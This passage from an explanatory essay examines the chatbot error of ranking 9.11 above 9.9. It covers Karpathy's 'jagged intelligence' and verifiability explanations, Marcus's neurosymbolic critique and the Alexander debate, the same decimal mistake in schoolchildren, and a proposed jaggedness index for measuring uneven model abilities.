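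We can learn little about decimals from these scores. Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Only 12 prompts belong to the general arithmetic category, which covers whole-number sums, money and simple addition. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A decimal question that all five models answered correctly every time could not have entered the exam.

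No one appears to have published a systematic test of whether the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families can correctly compare 9.11 with 9.9 or 9.8, or answer close variants. GPT-5's reasoning models solved the related subtraction at least 47 times out of 50 in August 2025, so current reasoning models very probably answer the original question correctly almost every time. Much less is known about models that reply without reasoning first.

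### Why fresh numbers make a better test

A perfect score on the 9.11 versus 9.9 question would now be hard to interpret. Since July 2024, the question and its correct answer have appeared in news stories, blog posts and research papers, and developers train new models on large amounts of recent web text. A model could have learned the answer to this question without getting better at comparing decimals. Some of the same pages quote chatbots saying that 9.11 is larger, so exposure to the question might not always help.

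No one has shown that a particular model memorized the answer. The GPT-5 case can't settle the question, because nobody in the forum thread reported asking the chat version to compare 9.11 and 9.9. If it had answered that correctly while still failing on 5.9 and 5.11, memorization would have been a likely explanation.

Testing a model on new pairs such as 6.7 and 6.13 would show whether it has learned to compare decimals or has memorized the answer, because a model that memorized it should do better on 9.9 and 9.11 than on the new pairs. Kelly and colleagues guarded against memorization in a similar way, by writing new questions and publishing only about a fifth of them.

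Such a test would need many more questions than people usually ask. A model that makes the error in 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of answering 50 questions without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The test would need about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of catching the error at least once. The questions should also vary in format, the order of the numbers and the amount of reasoning, since each of these has changed the answer before.

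## What the error was taken to show about jagged intelligence

Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence*, posted on X on July 25, 2024, used the 9.11/9.9 error as the first example of a wider pattern. The best language models could solve complex mathematics while failing at "some very dumb problems", and it was hard to predict which problems they would fail. GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier" instead of three. Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped.

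Karpathy also contrasted the models with people, whose abilities he described as highly correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood. He thought the flaws were "not fundamental", but that fixing them would take more than larger models. He considered the biggest gap to be a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", meaning that models are poor at identifying what they can and can't do. As a remedy, he suggested improving the training that follows the initial stage of predicting web text. Developers had mostly used that later training to teach models to imitate answers written by people.

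A lack of self-knowledge explains why models are confident in their wrong answers about 9.11 and 9.9, but not why they get the comparison wrong. A model that could recognize decimals as a weak spot might rewrite 9.9 as 9.90 or run a short program, and would at least sound less certain.

Karpathy's phrase had a forerunner in the "jagged technological frontier", a term from a 2023 paper by Ethan Mollick, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others, based on an experiment with office professionals. The frontier separates tasks that AI does easily from tasks that look about as hard but that AI can't do. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found that Mollick replied to Karpathy within three minutes and pointed him to the paper. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it, and O'Toole thinks it probably inspired him. Karpathy's version is more extreme,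 since he was comparing very hard tasks with very easy ones.

### Karpathy's later explanations

In his February 2025 video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy showed a chatbot choosing 9.11 and then correcting itself, but on a second try it didn't correct the mistake. He said that neurons associated with Bible verses "light up" on this question, and that the association interferes with the model's answer. He added that he hadn't read the paper on this finding and was repeating what the team had told him.

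Karpathy's retelling leaves out the best evidence, that the model's score improved when Transluce switched those neurons off. The phrase "light up" is also not quite right, since the neurons stood out by attribution rather than by activation. Karpathy also left out the neurons for dates and the September 11 attacks. He was fair in saying that the error was "not fully understood".

His general explanation of jaggedness changed more. In *Verifiability*, published in November 2025, Karpathy argued that models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. For this to work, the model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently and have each one scored automatically. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions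 far better than creative or strategic work, so models become especially capable in and around those fields. The AI researcher Jason Wei made much the same prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he expected a "jagged edge" with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to check.

The 9.11 error seems to fit this theory poorly, because few tasks are easier to check than comparing two decimals. A short program could write a million such questions and mark every answer. The chatbots that failed in July 2024 also came before OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, which *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) calls the first model trained in this way. This kind of training therefore can't have caused their unevenness. It may help explain the improvement since then, such as GPT-5's reasoning models doing better than its non-reasoning version on a related subtraction.

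In April 2026 Karpathy added a second factor to his explanation. According to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he attributed jaggedness to some combination of whether a skill is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. Companies build training exercises for skills that are worth money, and many checkable skills are not. His example was chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He said this was because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a large amount of chess data, though he was relying on something he had seen on the internet.

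This version can explain the decimal error, since there is little money in comparing 9.9 with 9.11, but it can also explain almost any other error. Companies rarely publish what they train on, so an outsider can always explain a failure afterward by saying that the company didn't care about that skill. To test the idea, someone would need a list of the training exercises before seeing the results. In his summary of the talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote that he was "not 100% satisfied" with it.

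By then Karpathy thought developers had patched the letter-counting errors, and he had a new favorite example. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, leading models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. He found it absurd that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganize 100,000 lines of code and still give this advice. The example fits his theory better than 9.11 does, because ordinary common sense is hard to turn into exercises that can be marked automatically.

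The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes him contrasting ChatGPT's free voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, with OpenAI's best paid coding model. This comparison is less useful because the two products run different models, so it provides little evidence about unevenness within a single model.

### Marcus's case for symbolic rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had long drawn a harsher conclusion from errors of this kind. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, published three days after Karpathy's post, Marcus (2024) argued that language models would never become reliable on their own. He compared them to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and is no help with 13 × 14. He wrote that they can go slightly beyond their training examples but do worse as problems become less familiar, and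 that they have no built-in way to check their work.

Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules like those in ordinary computer programs. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* illustrates what the rules would add with the equation *y* = 3*x* + 2, which works for any value of the variable *x*, including numbers no one has tried before. Decimals can be compared by a similarly general rule. If the whole-number parts are equal, the larger number is the one with the larger digit at the first decimal place where the two differ. A program that follows this rule compares 9.9 and 9.11 as reliably as any other pair.

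In July 2024 Marcus discussed altered riddles and long multiplications, not 9.11. Two days earlier, the writer Alberto Romero had made the connection to 9.11 in *Google's Math System is the Most Important AI News This Year* (Romero, 2024), which contrasted chatbots that put 9.11 above 9.9 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had just helped to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In AlphaProof, a language model proposes steps and a symbolic program checks them.

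The comparison is somewhat unfair to the chatbots because, as Marcus acknowledged, people had translated the Olympiad problems into formal mathematics before AlphaProof received them. In formal mathematics, 9.11 can only be a number, but the chatbots were given ordinary text, where it could also be a date or a software version.

Both 9.11 and 9.9 are common numbers, so comparing them is not an obvious case of an unfamiliar problem. The error more closely resembles those in Marcus's riddles. He described ChatGPT's response to a changed version of the old puzzle about a surgeon and an injured boy. It gave the standard solution, "his mother", although the new version had ruled that out. ChatGPT had answered the familiar puzzle instead of the one it was asked. If associations with version numbers, verses or dates contribute to the decimal error, they could work in a similar way.

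Sandoval found that changing the prompt format could reverse the answer, and Yuchi and colleagues could read correct comparisons from inside models that answered wrongly. These results are harder to explain if the models lacked the ability to compare decimals. They suggest that the models had much of what they needed but used it unreliably. Marcus could reply that a rule that works only in some formats isn't a general rule, and he would be right on that narrower point.

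But in the same essay he wrote that generative AI had reached a plateau and would "soon flame out". That forecast was wrong, as language models have since proved new theorems.

### Do fixed examples settle anything?

The main reply to Marcus predates the 9.11 error. In *My Bet*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI, somebody (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks that it fails, a larger model does those tasks, and the critics find new ones. As evidence, he noted that a newer version correctly answered four of six questions that GPT-3 had failed in tests by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

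In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that AI was becoming more likely to answer any given question correctly, but denied that this fixed the underlying fault, which he described as the lack of a model of the world. OpenAI might even have added the published questions to its training data, and nobody outside the company could check. Davis also noticed that Alexander had retested only the questions that the old version had failed, so his test could detect improvements but not new mistakes. When Davis ran the full set, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

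Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. But he rejected the inference that current failures would be permanent. GPT-3 was about 100 times the size of GPT-2 and reasoned better, and he saw no reason for improvement to stop short of human level. He suspected that human reasoning also grows out of pattern-matching, and gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning questions.

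Reasoning models strengthened Alexander's side. Benjamin Todd's 2025 post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* points out that these models do much better on such tasks because they can double-check their work, and that they are still language models with extra reinforcement learning. Both points bear directly on Marcus's claim that language models can't check themselves.

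Marcus kept to his position in *GPT-5*, from August 2025. He acknowledged that OpenAI had corrected some errors in counting the r's in "blueberry", but said that models still failed on problems that differed enough from their training. He also cited the new models as evidence for his own approach, arguing that a language model uses a symbolic system when it runs Python code, so its success supports neurosymbolic AI. On that definition, Qwen2.5-7B's correct answer on 9.8 and 9.11 after running a one-line program supports his view. GPT-5 nano's 50 correct subtractions out of 50 are weaker support unless written reasoning also counts as symbolic. Marcus does say that reasoning models borrow from symbolic methods, but counting written reasoning as symbolic would leave the two sides less to disagree about.

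Both men expected new failures to turn up, so more failures can't show whose view is right. A better test would use one type of problem, give the model no access to code, and make the questions progressively less familiar. For decimals, the test would need unusual formats and much longer numbers as well as new pairs.

The way accuracy falls as numbers get longer would also help show whether a model knows the rule for addition. People who know how to add still make mistakes on long sums, so some decline is compatible with knowing the rule. If a model applies the rule but has a small chance of slipping at each digit, its accuracy should fall smoothly with length. If it has no general rule, accuracy should drop sharply beyond the lengths it was trained on. The close-carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in long additions look more like occasional slips, which is mild evidence against Marcus.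 Their misalignment errors are harder to dismiss, since lining up the columns is part of the rule.

### The same mistake in people

Karpathy's contrast with people also needs qualifying, because people often make the decimal error too. Education researchers have studied it in schoolchildren for decades. In 1989 Lauren Resnick and colleagues described children who followed a "whole number rule", the same reading of decimals that appears in the chatbots' workings. Vicki Steinle and Kaye Stacey, who studied the mistake in Australian schools, call it "longer-is-larger" thinking. Some children do the opposite and choose the shorter decimal as larger, so they correctly choose 9.9 over 9.11, but for the wrong reason.

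Adults make the mistake too, as the Chinese poll after the *Singer* vote showed. In a related comparison, Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child's results prove little, but Alexander argued that nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she lacked some essential part of a mind.

A child who follows the whole-number rule, however, tends to apply it consistently, which is why researchers can identify the rule from a short set of well-chosen pairs. Llama did not apply it consistently to Transluce's questions. A child who misorders decimals also can't usually do competition mathematics, so the combination of abilities seems more peculiar to the models than the mistake itself.

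Karpathy's view later moved in this direction. In his review of 2025, he shared a diagram showing human intelligence as jagged "in its own different way". This view is easier to defend than his original claim that human abilities all improve together.

### Measuring jaggedness

If people are uneven as well, the useful question is how far a model's pattern of strengths differs from theirs. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind preprint, proposed a way to measure this. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary:

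*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A *z* of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. To stop extreme results from dominating, they cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The set of *z* values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of those values across *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

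*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*z* − *z̄*)² ]

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a *J* of 0. Morris and colleagues worked through an example with AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | *z* on AIME 2025 | *z* on ARC-AGI-1 | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

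The newer model is better at both tests and less jagged, because it improved more on its weaker test. Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and two tests are far too few to describe a model. The human baselines also differ, since the people who take AIME are much better at mathematics than average. Karpathy wrote in his review that he had lost trust in benchmarks because companies train on material close to the test questions. Such training could make a model's profile look smoother without making the model more reliable elsewhere.

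The index could also miss the 9.11 error. Morris and colleagues suggest that ten to twenty broad categories are a manageable number, but warn that too few can hide important dips. If a mathematics category contained 1,000 questions, ten of them decimal comparisons, a model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point, and its profile would still show a peak in mathematics.

Giving decimal comparison its own category would have the opposite effect. If the Chinese poll's 92% correct rate is used as a rough human baseline, the standard deviation for a single right-or-wrong question is √(0.92 × 0.08), or about 0.27. A model that always answers correctly then gets a *z* of about 0.3, while one that always fails gets −3.4, which is capped at −3. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Pro's AIME result, a *z* of 0.3 gives a *J* of about 0.85, and a *z* of −3 gives about 2.5. *J* can therefore depend as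 much on the choice of categories as on the model's behavior.

*Humanity's First Exam*, with its families of easy questions, comes closer to measuring the kind of error that surprised people in 2024. Morris and colleagues also recommend comparing a model's benchmark profile with the unevenness its users notice. A viral mistake can help with this comparison by pointing to a weakness that the benchmarks missed.

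A single mistake disproves the assumption that a model that can do hard mathematics must get every easier question right. It doesn't show how often the model fails, or whether a different model has the same weakness. It also has no bearing on whether a theorem the model has proved is true, because people and programs can check the proof step by step. A decimal comparison in a chatbot's advice about a bill or a dose usually gets no such check, so the model's record on hard problems is a poor substitute for testing it on easy ones.
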